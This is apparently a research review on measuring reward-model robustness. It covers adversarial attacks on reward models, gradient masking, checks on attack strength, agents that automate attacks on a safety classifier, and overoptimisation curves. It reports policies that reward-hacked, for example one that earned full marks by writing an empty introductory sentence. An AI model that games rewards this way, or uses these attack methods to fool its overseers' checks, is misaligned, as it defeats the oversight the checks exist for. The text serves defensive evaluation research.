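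The closest thing to a strong fresh attack was training a half-billion-parameter policy on maths problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. The team ran the training ten times with the original judge and ten times with the hardened one. The median number of wrong answers the judge approved fell from 168 to 40 per run of 8,000 responses. Five runs with the original judge had at least 200 such errors, but none with the hardened judge did. The policy's main exploit had been to write nothing, which it had discovered without help from the list. Hardening nearly eliminated this exploit, which suggests that the protection carried over to a new one. The team also tried a 7-billion-parameter policy, but only against the original judge.

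The same experiment with Omni-Judge was uninformative because the small policy never found the judge's weaknesses, even before the judge was hardened. A team that had trained a policy only on the hardened judge would have seen no reward hacking and might have credited the hardening.

### Hardening against some flaws and testing on others

A fixed benchmark can also measure carry-over if it covers many kinds of flaw and developers harden the model against only a few. Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench to test HARVE, their edit to the scoring layer. The benchmark covers 13 kinds of flaw, including invented authority, missing caveats and polished writing that hides errors.

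About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs. Without matched lengths, a reward model that prefers longer answers would fail for that reason alone.

Eight unedited reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but the rates differed widely by type of flaw. One model that scored 74% overall chose the good answer in only 21% of pairs where the flawed version left out necessary caveats.

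For each model, Liu and colleagues chose the three or four legal and professional flaws that it handled worst and edited its scoring layer to correct them. On new pairs with those flaws, the preference for good answers rose by 15 to 36 percentage points. On pairs with other flaws, it changed little, from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 4.4. Liu and colleagues present this stability as a strength because the edit did little damage elsewhere, but those pairs also contain exploits, and the edit gave little extra protection against them. Carry-over was larger in a few cases, such as one model whose accuracy on off-topic answers rose from 47% to 65%.

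The benchmark works well for finding weaknesses and comparing models on the same examples. A model that fails on a pair has made a real error, but a high score is harder to interpret because GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed answers without trying to maximise any reward model's score.

### Several optimisers against the same models

Tamber and colleagues measured carry-over by running new attacks on each hardened model. They trained seven versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama. One had ordinary training, five had one type of adversarial training each, and the last combined four of those types.

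Rudimentary training makes small random edits, such as deleting a character or repeating a word, and penalises the model if the edited text scores higher than the original. HotFlip training applies the same penalty to a token swap chosen by gradients, and injection training applies it when an unrelated sentence is added to the text. PGD training changes the token embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the model's loss. Paraphrase training pushes the scores of a text and its paraphrase closer together. The combined version uses all of these except paraphrase training.

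The tests used 100 prompts on which every version already ranked the preferred response above three rejected ones. Three of the attacks edit a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one, so each of their success rates is based on 300 attempts. All three use the same beam search, with 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. They differ only in whether the edits come from random changes, gradients, or a masked language model, which suggests words that fit a gap in a text. The fourth attack adds an unrelated sentence to the preferred response and succeeds if the score rises at all.

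The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Training | Random edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Rudimentary | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
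| Injection | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrase | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

HotFlip training cut the success rate of HotFlip swaps from 95.3% to 68.3%, but masked-model swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time. Combining the methods lowered the HotFlip rate to 64.7% and left the masked-model rate at 97.0%. At the strongest setting of HotFlip training, HotFlip swaps succeeded 42.0% of the time and masked-model swaps 89.7%. A developer who repeated only the HotFlip attack at that setting would have concluded that most of the rejected responses were now safe.

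The masked-model attack succeeded more often than HotFlip, even though it needs only the reward model's scores and HotFlip also needs gradients. HotFlip can choose from the whole vocabulary, so it could probably have made most of the swaps the masked model suggested. Its lower success rate is therefore better evidence of how well it searches than of how many exploits remain.

Some of the masked-model successes may not be real exploits. Swapping many words for plausible alternatives can change what a response says, and Tamber and colleagues did not check the edited responses against a gold reward. In one of their examples, the edited answer to a harmful request ends by saying that the content is illegal, so it could deserve a higher score.

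Protection against edits and protection against added sentences were largely separate. Injection training nearly eliminated the added-sentence attack, while the other methods used alone reduced it only slightly. PGD training was erratic, with the attack's success rising to about 4% at both weaker and stronger settings than the one in the table. Protection carried over more in the other direction, as injection training slowed all three editing attacks more than PGD training did.

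Tamber and colleagues also attacked a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, built on the same Llama model but trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they know, without adversarial training. HotFlip swaps succeeded against it 68.3% of the time, the same rate as against their HotFlip-trained version, but took more steps on average. Masked-model swaps succeeded 89.7% of the time. Better preference data may therefore improve robustness as much as this kind of hardening. The family's 8-billion-parameter model was easier to attack than the 3-billion one, so size alone did not improve robustness.

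### Success as a function of budget

Tamber and colleagues treat the number of steps as the better measure because their large budget pushes most success rates towards 100%, where differences are hard to see. For example, HotFlip training lowered the success rate of masked-model swaps by only 2.3 percentage points but raised the average number of steps from 48.6 to 76.2. Some of its protection therefore carried over, slowing the attack without stopping it.

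Both measures come from a single curve. Let $S(b)$ be the share of attacks that have succeeded after $b$ steps. The reported success rate is the curve's height at the end, $S(512)$. Tamber and colleagues record a failed attack as 512 steps, so the average is

$$\bar N = \sum_{b=0}^{511}\big(1 - S(b)\big),$$

which is the area above the curve. It combines how often the attack fails with how long the successful attempts take. For HotFlip swaps against the ordinary model, the 4.7% of failures contribute about 24 steps to the average of 93.8, so the successful attacks took about 73 steps each. Against the HotFlip-trained model they took about 140.

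Suppose attacks on an unhardened model succeed at a constant rate, after 100 steps on average. One defence makes every attack take four times as long. Another removes all exploits on 60% of prompts and changes nothing on the rest.

| Budget in steps | Unhardened | Exploits take four times as long | No exploits on 60% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 12% | 16% |
| 128 | 72% | 27% | 29% |
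| 512 | 99% | 72% | 40% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 99% | 40% |

At 128 steps, the two defences look equally good. At 2,048 steps, the first barely lowers the attack's success rate, while the second still protects 60% of prompts. They differ in whether the success rate is still rising when the test ends, which can't be seen from a single success rate or from an average taken up to the same budget.

Tamber and colleagues attacked a dense retriever, a model that scores how well a passage matches a search query. They used random edits before and after strong rudimentary training. With 8 beams, 8 edits per beam and 128 steps, training reduced the attack's success rate from 72.2% to 9.3%. With 16 beams, 16 edits per beam and 512 steps, the rate fell only from 99.7% to 78.0%. The larger search scored up to 16 times as many candidates. Someone who ran only the smaller search would have concluded that hardening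 stopped nearly nine in ten of the attacks that used to work, although most of them still succeed with a larger search.

An attack's success rate can level off while other prompts are still vulnerable. *AdvJudge-Zero* reports how often a list of strings fools a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge as the list grows, starting with the most effective strings. One string fools it on 32.7% of prompts, ten on 61.5%, fifty on 69.7% and seventy on 71.0%. The curve looks almost flat by then, but the full list of 936 strings fools the judge on 99.85%. The best strings mostly work on the same prompts, and the weaker ones cover the rest. A tester who sees a plateau should therefore try a different source of candidates before concluding that the remaining prompts are safe.

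The budget also has to suit the claim. The larger search's budget of about 131,000 candidates per response seems reasonable given that the policy-training runs in the same study each generated about 330,000 responses (roughly 640 steps of 512). The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the training responses are spread over many prompts, but a policy can apply an exploit it learns on one prompt to all the others.

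### Policies trained on the hardened models

Tamber and colleagues then checked whether the combined hardening also helps in ordinary use. They trained 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama policies against reward models of the same size, which were either ordinary or hardened at medium or high strength. They ran each combination with two settings of the drift penalty.

The policies trained on hardened models generally drifted less from their starting point, and least with the strongest hardening. For the 8-billion-parameter policies, the team also had Google's Gemini 3 Flash compare responses to 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. At the weaker drift penalty, it preferred the policy trained with medium-strength hardening in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained on the ordinary reward model in 42.6%, with the rest tied. At the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.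 On a scale from −2 to 2, the average advantage of medium-strength hardening was 0.07 points at the weaker penalty and 0.10 at the stronger, both statistically significant. High-strength hardening gave nearly the same results.

Better accuracy could explain the gain from medium-strength hardening, because that reward model also scored about one percentage point higher than the ordinary one on standard benchmarks. It is less likely to explain the gain from high-strength hardening, where accuracy differed by only 0.2 points and the loss on held-out pairs was slightly worse. The policies still improved by a similar amount, which suggests that robustness itself helped.

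Lower drift is harder to interpret, because a policy may drift less either because it finds fewer exploits or because it learns more slowly for some other reason. The significance tests cover variation between prompts, not between training runs, so a second run might give a somewhat different advantage. The optimisation was also mild enough that even the policies trained on the ordinary reward model were clearly better than the model they started from. The experiment therefore can't show how the hardened models would hold up under much stronger optimisation, where Adv-RM's benefits mainly appeared.

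Masked-model swaps made 97% of rejected responses outscore the preferred ones on a 3-billion-parameter model with the same combined hardening. A policy trained under a drift penalty would probably rarely write most of those edited responses. So the hardened models can be better training targets and still have exploits on almost every prompt the team tested.

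## When a fresh attack fails for the wrong reason

HotFlip swaps failed on many responses where masked-model swaps succeeded, which suggests that a fresh attack can fail just because its search is poor. Poor searches have a few well-understood causes, which testers can check for before they trust a low success rate.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is the best-known cause. Athalye and colleagues use the term for a defence that "does not have useful gradients". The exploits still exist, but an attack can no longer find them by following the gradient of the score. Athalye and colleagues found three forms of the problem in image classifiers, and each could also arise in a reward model.

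Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative. For example, if developers round a reward model's score to the nearest whole number, most small changes to a response leave the rounded score the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. At a raw score of 3.1, the gradient doesn't show which changes would move the raw score towards 3.5, where the reward becomes 4. A hard threshold has the same effect. If every response above a raw score of 5 earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the gradient is zero on both sides of the threshold.

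Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. For instance, developers might score a randomly chosen half of each response's sentences, so that every run gives a different gradient. Suppose the true slope in some direction is 1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. A single gradient then has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 400 gradients cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 and gives the right sign 98% of the time.

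Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when the gradient passes through a long chain of computations that each multiply it. If a defence puts the response through ten cleaning steps before scoring it, and each step shrinks the gradient to a tenth, the attack receives one ten-billionth of the original gradient. A saturated score can shrink the gradient by a similar amount in a single step. If a reward model converts its raw score $s$ into a number between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma(s)$, the slope at $s = -20$ is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, which one common 16-bit number format rounds to zero. The conversion doesn't change the order of any two responses, so every exploit still works.

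A tester who knows about the masking can often get around it. If the score is rounded or saturated, attacking the raw score is enough. In other cases, Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient by replacing the masking step with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over many random draws. One defence they studied resized and padded each image at random, and its developers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradients reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

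A flat score can stop policy training, even though gradient masking in the strict sense can't, because the training doesn't use the reward model's gradient. If all eight responses in a group earn 0, their advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If only one response in 10,000 passes the threshold, fewer than one group in a thousand contains a success to learn from.

Developers can also cause masking accidentally. During adversarial training, a model can lower its loss by learning either to recognise bad responses or to make its gradients point the wrong way, which Athalye and colleagues mention as a known failure of earlier defences. Results for the HotFlip-trained reward model of Tamber and colleagues are consistent with masking. Masked-model swaps, which need only the scores, beat HotFlip by 4 percentage points on the ordinary model and by almost 29 on the hardened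 one. But the same pattern would appear if the training had removed real exploits that only HotFlip tends to find, or if some masked-model edits had improved the responses.

### An attack that optimises the wrong thing

An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong quantity, as in the earlier example of an attack on only one model of an ensemble. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) raised the measured success rate against one defended language model from 2% to 50% by changing only what the attack optimised.

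A correct objective can mislead an optimiser too, if it has several terms whose gradients point in different directions. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks that try to raise an image classifier's score for a wrong label and lower its score for the right one at the same time. In the paper's simplest example, an attack may move an input by up to 2 units either way. The term for the right label has the steeper slope and moves the input to +2, where the attack fails. Following the other term alone would have moved it to −2, where the attack succeeds. Ma and colleagues built an attack that works on the terms one at a time before combining them, and tried it on 17 adversarially trained classifiers. For six of them, it lowered the measured robustness by more than 2% compared with the best single existing attack.

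That is a modest correction, but Ma and colleagues add that the usual checks for masked gradients don't detect the problem. Attacks on reward models can have the same problem whenever they combine the score with a penalty, such as one for unnatural text. If the penalty is steeper than the score at the starting point, the search may settle on fluent text with a low score, even though a slightly less fluent response would have succeeded.

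### A reward model that resisted one attack and failed another

The clearest example among reward models comes from *Reward Under Attack*, in which Tiwari and colleagues tested three process reward models in three ways. The models were Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, with 7 billion. All three score the steps of a maths solution between 0 and 1.

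Tiwari and colleagues first tested the two larger models on a fixed set of edited solutions. Edits that kept the meaning, such as rewording a step, changed scores by at most 0.04 on average. Edits that introduced errors lowered Qwen's scores more than Skywork's. When the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average and Skywork's by 0.45. When a step contained an invented assumption, they fell by 0.78 and 0.15. Both models were poor at detecting that a solution belonged to a different question. Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork as better at this, but their summary statistics show a larger average fall for Qwen, 0.32 against 0.20. A developer choosing by these averages would have picked Qwen.

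For the second test, the researchers took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and used the relaxation method to find tokens that raised the solutions' scores. They then tried the same tokens on eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition. For the third test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems with the reward model's score as the only reward.

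| | Skywork-1.5B | Skywork-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions, no added tokens | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 |
| Best score with 1 token | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.355 |
| Best score with 50 tokens | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.354 |
| Best score with 100 tokens | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 |
| New solutions, before and after adding 100 tokens | 0.305 → 0.924 | 0.320 → 0.377 | 0.287 → 0.245 |
| Reward after policy training | above 0.8 | not tested | 1.0 |
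| Accuracy during policy training | 3–4% at best | not tested | fell to 0% |

The token attack broke Skywork-1.5B, barely changed Skywork-7B's scores and made Qwen's worse. Tiwari and colleagues write that Qwen "resists optimization entirely". Yet when they trained a policy against the same model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps. The policy had stopped solving problems and answered every one with the same sentence, which introduced a step-by-step solution that never followed. The sentence contains no mathematical error, so a model trained to find the first wrong step had no wrong step to find. In the first test, deleting the question had lowered Qwen's average score by only 0.07, which may have been an early sign of this weakness. It suggests that the score depended mostly on the steps and little on whether they answered the question.

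The policy trained on Skywork-1.5B failed differently, by writing elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out why the reward model scored these solutions highly, Tiwari and colleagues had them reworded without changing the mathematics. On new problems, training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. They conclude that style accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% probably didn't come from better mathematics either, since accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%.

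### How the lowest step decided the outcome

The two reward models combine their step scores differently. For Skywork, Tiwari and colleagues used the score of the last step. For Qwen, they used the lowest score of any step,

$$R = \min_i r_i, \qquad \nabla R = \nabla r_{k} \quad\text{with } k = \arg\min_i r_i,$$

so the gradient depends only on whichever step is currently the worst. Suppose a flawed solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. The attack sees only the slope of the third step. Once it has lifted that step above 0.2, the fourth becomes the worst and the gradient changes abruptly. The added tokens influence every step that follows them, so a change that helps one step may hurt another. Tiwari and colleagues think that this is why the attack on Qwen failed.

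The attacks also placed the tokens differently. On Skywork, the tokens came after the solution, where they could directly affect the one score that counted. On Qwen, the researchers had to put them between the question and the solution, because tokens added after a wrong step can't change that step's score. Both attacks left the flawed solution in place.

A policy writes the whole response, so it can leave out steps that would score badly, and the rule makes this more rewarding. If each step has an independent 90% chance of scoring above 0.9, every step of a ten-step solution scores above 0.9 only 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a one-step response. The rule that seems to have protected Qwen from added tokens therefore probably helped the policy find its exploit.

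This explanation doesn't cover Skywork-7B, which used the last step's score, yet that score barely changed. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the model's size. They may be right, but they didn't train a policy against it, so the evidence for its robustness is the same kind of failed token attack that had made Qwen look safe.

This does not prove that Qwen's gradients were masked. The two attacks searched different spaces, and there may be no sequence of 100 inserted tokens that gets a flawed solution a high score under the lowest-step rule. If so, the first attack's failure is good evidence about those insertions, but not about the model's robustness to other attacks. The gradients were also of some use. Tiwari and colleagues found that, with 100 tokens on Qwen, the region of high scores around optimised tokens was nearly four times as large as the region around random ones. To test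 for masking, a tester would have to search over the same inserted tokens using only scores, and see whether that search succeeds where the gradient-based one failed.

The experiment was also small, with token results from only eight solutions and one random seed. Before any attack, Qwen's average score was 0.658 on one set of eight flawed solutions and 0.287 on the other, so a change of 0.1 or 0.2 may be mostly noise. The low accuracies may not be due to the reward model, because AIME problems are very hard for a policy of this size and it might have learned little even from a perfect reward. But a reward model that gives full marks to a sentence with no solution in it has made an error, whatever the policy could have learned. The case is good evidence that one failed attack reveals little about a reward model's robustness, though it is weak evidence about why this attack failed.

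### Checks on the attack

A tester can often tell that an attack is weak without knowing a stronger one. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, each of which amounts to comparing attacks when we already know which should do better.

The first two concern limits. An attack with more freedom should succeed more often, because it can still do everything it could do before. So should an attack with a larger budget, as the curves in the previous section showed. An attack with no limits should always succeed. For a reward model, a tester can let the optimiser rewrite the entire response and judge the result only by its score. The reference response is then somewhere in the search space, so an optimiser that can't match the reference's score is too weak to be trusted on a harder task.

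The token attack on Qwen did badly by this standard. Inserting one optimised token cut the score from 0.658 to 0.355, so the attacker would have done better to insert nothing. On Skywork-7B, 100 tokens did no better than 50. A 100-token sequence can't turn into a shorter one, so small falls in score prove little. But results like these are a reason to doubt the attack before praising the model.

The other three signs come from comparing attacks. An attack that recomputes the gradient after every step should beat one that takes a single large step. Random sampling should not find exploits that a gradient attack misses. An attack that can read the model's weights should beat one that can't. The defence with the unusual pixel encoding failed this last check in its original evaluation. Its developers reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attack they had designed specially, but adversarial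 images made for a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, so the white-box attack was weaker than one made without access to the model. This comparison is only fair when both attacks search the same space, so it doesn't apply directly to the two attacks on Qwen.

Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not catch every case, but other researchers began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained image classifier. Its original evaluation had found none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained new classifiers with and without the noise and attacked each in two ways.

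| Classifier, larger limit on alterations | Accuracy under single-step attack | Accuracy under ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 61.72% | 50.94% |
| Noise, ordinary gradients | 71.24% | 60.60% |
| Noise, gradients averaged over 25 draws | 60.64% | 44.50% |

With ordinary gradients, the noise seemed to add almost ten percentage points of robustness against the stronger attack, but with averaged gradients the noisy classifier was more than six points worse than the one without noise. The ten-step attack still beat the single-step attack in every row, as expected, because the noise had weakened both, and comparing two attacks can't reveal a weakness they share.

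Popovic and colleagues didn't rerun the five checks on their own classifiers, so the counterexample partly relies on the original evaluation. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the list, but caution that even the longer list may miss some cases. An attack that fails any check therefore needs more work, but one that passes them all may still be weak.

### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

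A more direct test is to give the attack something it ought to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare the evaluation of a defence to a proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to an error in one line, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, they argue, a critic should be able to reject a robustness claim by showing that the attack used to test it was too weak, without breaking the defence.

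Their test keeps the defended classifier's internal layers and replaces only the last one. For each test image, they sample slightly altered versions and versions altered as much as the rules allow, then train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. The heavily altered images now get a different label from the original, so the modified model is certain to have adversarial examples. They run the original attack on this model and require it to find one at least 95% of the time. They also run a purely random attack, because if random guessing can find the adversarial examples, the original attack's success doesn't show that its optimiser works.

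Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Others had already broken nine of those 11 defences. For the two that had not been broken, the test led the researchers to the flaw in the original attack. One attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time because a coding mistake let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack. After the researchers corrected the mistake and allowed more steps, the attack found every planted weakness, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less. The other attack did not account for a detector that was part of the defence. An attack that did reduced the defence's reported accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

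Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-weakness test. In one, the attack itself was sound, but the developers had aimed it at the label the model predicted instead of the true label, so on some images it corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't catch this because the modified model makes no mistakes before the attack. In the other, the planted weaknesses were so easy to find that random guessing found more than 75% of them. The test can also fail attacks that work. Four improved attacks each broke a defence but missed some of the planted weaknesses, which suggests that even stronger attacks on those defences exist.

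The method should suit reward models well, because most of them also end in a single linear layer. Suppose a tester picks a bad response $y_*$ from the search space, whose score is $G$ points below that of the reference $y_0$. If $h_*$ and $h_0$ are the vectors that the language model produces for the two responses and $d = h_* - h_0$, the tester can change the head's weights to

$$w' = w + (G + \kappa)\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}.$$

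The bad response now beats the reference by exactly $\kappa$ points. If the reference scores 4 and the bad response scores −1, then $G = 5$, and with $\kappa = 0.5$ the bad response is now half a point ahead. The change will also raise the scores of some similar responses, so the tester again needs the random attack for comparison. For an attack by policy training, the tester could instead add a bonus for a harmless phrase that the starting policy writes at a known rate, say once in 10,000 responses, and see whether training finds the bonus.

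The share of planted weaknesses that an attack recovers indicates how much its failures are worth. Suppose that, before any attack, a tester thinks there is an even chance of an exploit on a given prompt, and that the attack would find a real exploit as often as a planted one, with probability $q$. After a failed attack, the chance that an exploit exists is

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-q)}{1 - 0.5\,q}.$$

With $q = 0.95$ it is about 5%. With $q = 0.04$, the figure for the miscoded attack above, it is 49%, so the tester has learned almost nothing from the failure. The calculation depends heavily on real exploits being as easy to find as planted ones. A tester who plants rare phrases might learn little about the attack's chances of finding an exploit like Qwen's, where the policy had to stop answering altogether.

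### Can anyone automate the search?

All of this takes skilled work, and most developers would rather run a standard tool. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences and concluded that adaptive attacks must always be carefully tuned to the defence, which rules out a standard tool. Later research has automated parts of this work.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that automatically adapts existing attacks to a given defence. It was clearly stronger than AutoAttack, the leading standard tool, on ten of 24 defended image classifiers, finding between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. On the other 14, it did about as well or better. According to the paper, truly new attacks were still out of reach of full automation.

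Language-model agents, which can read a defence's code and write their own code, were the next candidates. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 75 defences of image classifiers, counting a defence as broken if the agent cut accuracy to less than half. The best agent broke 75% of the 24 defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises. A different model did best on the other 51, which were in their researchers' original code. It broke 21% of those and 54% of the exercises.

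Of the 51 real defences, the most successful agent got 31 running in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. Where masked gradients still made the attack fail at the last stage, the agent never found the right fix. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of one software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Forty defences survived the most successful agent, but for half of them it had never produced a working model to attack. The agents ran on models from early 2025 or before, so the success rates are weak evidence of what agents can do now, but a coding failure can still be mistaken for robustness.

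*Claudini* (2026) reports much stronger results on a narrower task. Agents tried to write better attack algorithms for language models, starting with a library of more than 30 published ones and a script that measured performance. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, which is similar to a reward model's job. On 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, the best existing algorithm got past the classifier 48% of the time, and the best algorithms from two independent runs did so 75% and 80% of the time. A second target was a 70-billion-parameter model that its developers had adversarially trained against prompt injection. The success rate against this model rose from 82% to 100%, although the agents had developed the algorithm on smaller, unrelated models and a different task.

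Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning published methods, and agents that started from a single method instead of the full library did far worse. *Claudini* argues that such a search should become the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. Its results show that an ordinary tester's tools can miss much of what a better optimiser would find with the same access to the model. But people had chosen the objective, the access and the search space in advance, and the agents improved only the optimiser. Tramèr and colleagues were most concerned with those choices, which differ from defence to defence. For Qwen's reward model, a better optimiser for inserted tokens might have found nothing more, because the exploit that mattered required deleting the solution.

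## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A high-scoring response found by an optimiser is an exploit only if it doesn't deserve its score, so every attack success rate depends on also measuring the responses' true quality. Those quality measurements have errors too, which can make a hardened reward model look better or worse than it is.

### Measures of true quality

Testers use five kinds of gold measure.

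| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated gold model | A large reward model plays the part of human annotators | Its own errors count as the truth |
| Human raters | People compare two responses | They are expensive, and appearances can mislead them |
| Checkable answers | An answer key or a program confirms the result | Most requests have no answer key |
| Stronger model as rater | A language model compares two responses | It may make the same errors as the model under attack |
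| Structural criterion | A response already known to be worse outscores a better one | The attack may have changed which one is better |

The structural criterion, which Tamber and colleagues used, takes the least work because annotators have already ranked the responses. But they ranked the original text, and their ranking may no longer hold after a hundred edits.

The measured success rate also depends on the threshold for success. Bukharin and colleagues used two criteria. Under the looser one, an attack succeeds if the target scores one response higher and the gold model scores the other higher. Two similar responses can meet this criterion by chance. In the synthetic test of Adv-RM, the synonym attack met it on 18.8% of test prompts but never met the strict criterion.

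An attack's success is least open to dispute when the answers can be checked. For example, a policy trained on Qwen's process reward model earned full marks with an accuracy of 0%, so it was immediately clear that the reward model was wrong.

### Proxy and gold curves

The standard picture of over-optimisation comes from a simulated gold model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, or proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* explains that the gold model is larger because human preferences are too complex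 for a reward model to capture fully, so the gold model should also be too complex for the proxy to copy.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted the gold score with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

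where $R$ is the gain over the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for a given reward model. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

The second derivative, $-\beta/d$, is negative, so this is a maximum. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, where the KL divergence is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

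With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, chosen for easy arithmetic, $d^* = e^2 \approx 7.39$, so the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 55, with a gain of 1.48. The gain falls to 1.24 at a divergence of 144, and it is back to zero at about 403.

For best-of-*n*, the fitted curve was $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this form from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions for $n$ up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near the start of training.

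If the proxy's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. They found that $\beta$ decreased smoothly as the proxy grew, while $\alpha$ hardly changed, and they interpret the lower $\beta$ as greater robustness.

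A simulated gold model can also be plainly wrong. One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold model gave the correct answer, a sponge, a score of 0.48, and gave 0.55 to a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles. Best-of-*n* selected the pothole sentence at $n = 30{,}000$.

### What later research confirms and revises

Later experiments have found the same rise and fall with other kinds of reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, but the best-of-*n* formula fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the logarithm in the reinforcement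 learning formula. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar curve for rewards based on rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). On medical questions outside the training set, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clear rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived such a rule, the limit described earlier. For their smallest reward models, though, plain logarithmic growth fitted the peak gold gain as well as the predicted square root of the logarithm did. They tested best-of-*n* and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not test policy training or human preferences.

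Optimising against a proxy with errors can make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. For instance, a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-*n* can't exploit it.

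The main revision concerns training with a drift penalty, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton left out of most of their experiments. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with an ordinary penalty and averaged two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold measure. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, while the proxy score kept rising. To measure the difference, they use the share of the proxy's gain that the gold measure doesn't confirm,

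$$1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{gold}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}},$$

with both scores on a common scale. After 600 steps it was between 41% and 66%, depending on the combination of policy and reward model.

A plateau is compatible with the older curve, which is nearly flat around its peak. In the example above, the gain stays between 1.44 and 1.48 as the divergence rises from 36 to 81. A penalty that keeps the policy in that region would produce what Wang and colleagues saw. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell slightly.

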